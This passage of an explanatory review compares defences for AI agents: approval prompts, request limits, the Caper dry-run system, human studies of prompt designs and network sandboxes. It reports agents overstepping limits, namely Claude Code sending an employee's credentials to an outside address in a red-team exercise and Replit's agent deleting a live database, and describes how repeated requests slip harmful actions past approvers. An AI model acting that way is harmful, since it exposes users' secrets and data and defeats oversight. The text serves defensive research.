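
The result in the top row doesn't depend on the approver's vigilance, because the gateway runs only what it stored. The other improvements require the approver to read the trusted part of the prompt. An approver who believed the agent's explanation didn't benefit until the researchers removed it, which cut the attack success rate to 5%. This is a good reason to leave the explanation out, although the language models did equally well with or without it.

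The refusal rate for harmless requests was higher partly because the researchers used dummy text in place of real message contents. Most of the refusals cited that text, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. Real users may also object to unfamiliar details, and showing more information gives them more to object to.

Even when the gateway limited how many requests an agent could make, repeated requests still got a harmful action past a simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials. The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted prompt on the user's own computer. A phone should help when an attack takes over the computer's display, but none of the attacks in the experiments did this.

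Many existing tools don't even ensure that the agent takes the action the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for building agents. In four of the eight they could test for this, the action could change after approval. None of the seven they could test for floods of requests limited the number. Developers can add both protections themselves, so a security team has to check the finished product as well as the framework.

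### Showing what a command does

A confirmation prompt can display a command exactly without showing the code it runs. The same command to clean and rebuild a project might delete temporary files when run in one folder and source code when run in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs the command before anyone approves it.

Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace and records what happens. It writes a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and the secret information it read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy.

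Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a harmful tool. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Auto Mode. Caper blocked a needed command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

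The method suits changes to files better than emails or payments, because nobody can take back a message that a trial run has sent. Caper therefore disables outside connections during the trial. The approver was a language model, and nobody has shown that people would read the reports equally well. A typical report is about four kilobytes, roughly a printed page, which is a lot to read before every command.

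### Showing the longer chain to people

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on people. In their example of the report for the auditor, the request is harmful only because the agent has already filled the file with private invoice rows. Their prompt makes this visible by repeating the user's original restriction, showing the exact action and adding one sentence about the combined effect. In this case, the user reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether this is a violation.

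The conventional prompt was one of four interfaces in their experiment, which collected 960 decisions from 80 participants.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
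| Adds the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the full log, which lowered approval of harmful requests by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt. Stating the combined effect lowered approval by another 8.3 points, but that difference is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the plausible range is from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4.

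The fuller prompts also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, but this increase was small compared with the increase in harmful requests refused. Out of 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests, people shown the fullest design would refuse about 31 more harmful ones and about six more legitimate ones than people shown the conventional prompt. In ordinary use, however, nearly all requests are legitimate. If one request in 100 is harmful, the same rates would mean about 19 extra refusals of legitimate requests for each extra harmful one stopped.

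A persistent attacker would still have a good chance of success. If each decision is independent, users would approve at least one of three harmful requests 91% of the time with the conventional prompt and 56% of the time with the fullest one. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with the combined statement, the same as with the log.

The participants saw correct statements, but a real product would have to work out the combined effect itself. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring program separately, without participants. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised an alarm or reported missing information on seven of 120 harmless cases. If it missed a violation, the user would see a reassuring prompt, and nobody has tested whether people would notice the mistake.

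People took about twice as long to read the fullest prompt as the conventional one, which would be hard to sustain if an agent asked constantly. Fifty conventional prompts at the median time would take about 14 minutes. If a sandbox cut them to eight, a person could spend 33 seconds on each and finish in under five minutes. Asking less often could therefore free enough time to show more in each prompt. No published test on people has combined the two, so it is unknown whether users would stay attentive over weeks of use.

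### Better prompts or firmer limits

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in these decisions and that better prompts can make their involvement effective. A user's instructions never cover every case, and sometimes only the user knows whether an action is acceptable. A more capable model can't recover a preference that nobody has expressed, and an attacker who can mislead the agent may also mislead the model that checks it. Most of the Auto Mode misses that Anthropic examined concerned consent rather than danger, which supports the point about preferences. The best evidence from people that better prompts help is the study by Hossain and colleagues, in which harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2%.

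Wang and colleagues also point out that all 21 products relied on people for safety in some way, rather than on a model alone. This shows what companies thought prudent in April 2026, but it isn't evidence that their safeguards worked. Since August, Claude Code, one of the 21 products, has let a second model make most approval decisions by default.

Anthropic puts more weight on limiting what the agent can reach. Its most persuasive evidence is a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request. In 24 of 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the employee's secret credentials to an outside address. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions finds nothing unusual, because the user gave the instructions. A confirmation prompt might not have helped either, because the employee had already accepted the task as routine.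 Blocking the outside connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft even if no one was paying attention.

The monitoring program built by Hossain and colleagues also did well when it blocked actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, it reduced the share of attacks that caused a forbidden effect from 43% to 5% for one model and from 48% to 6% for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the program received incomplete records of the agent's actions and blocked every uncertain case, only 76.7% of harmless tasks succeeded. Hossain and colleagues suggest that it should block clear violations and refer uncertain cases to a person, which would reserve prompts for decisions that a person can improve.

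The two positions overlap, because Wang and colleagues count setting limits as a form of human participation. They differ on how much to decide in advance and how much to leave until the agent asks. Limits have the better record against harm that no legitimate task requires, such as a coding agent sending credentials to a stranger. They do little when the same action is right in one task and wrong in another. A network limit that lets the agent send summary totals to the auditor also lets it send raw invoices, while a prompt that shows the attachment's contents gives the user a chance to notice the invoices.

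Limits should therefore come first, with prompts for the actions that the limits have to leave open. People still have to maintain those limits. Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability needs configuring in a sandbox and that tasks that need outside access break the isolation. An impatient user may loosen the limits, just as a user tired of prompts turns them off. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.
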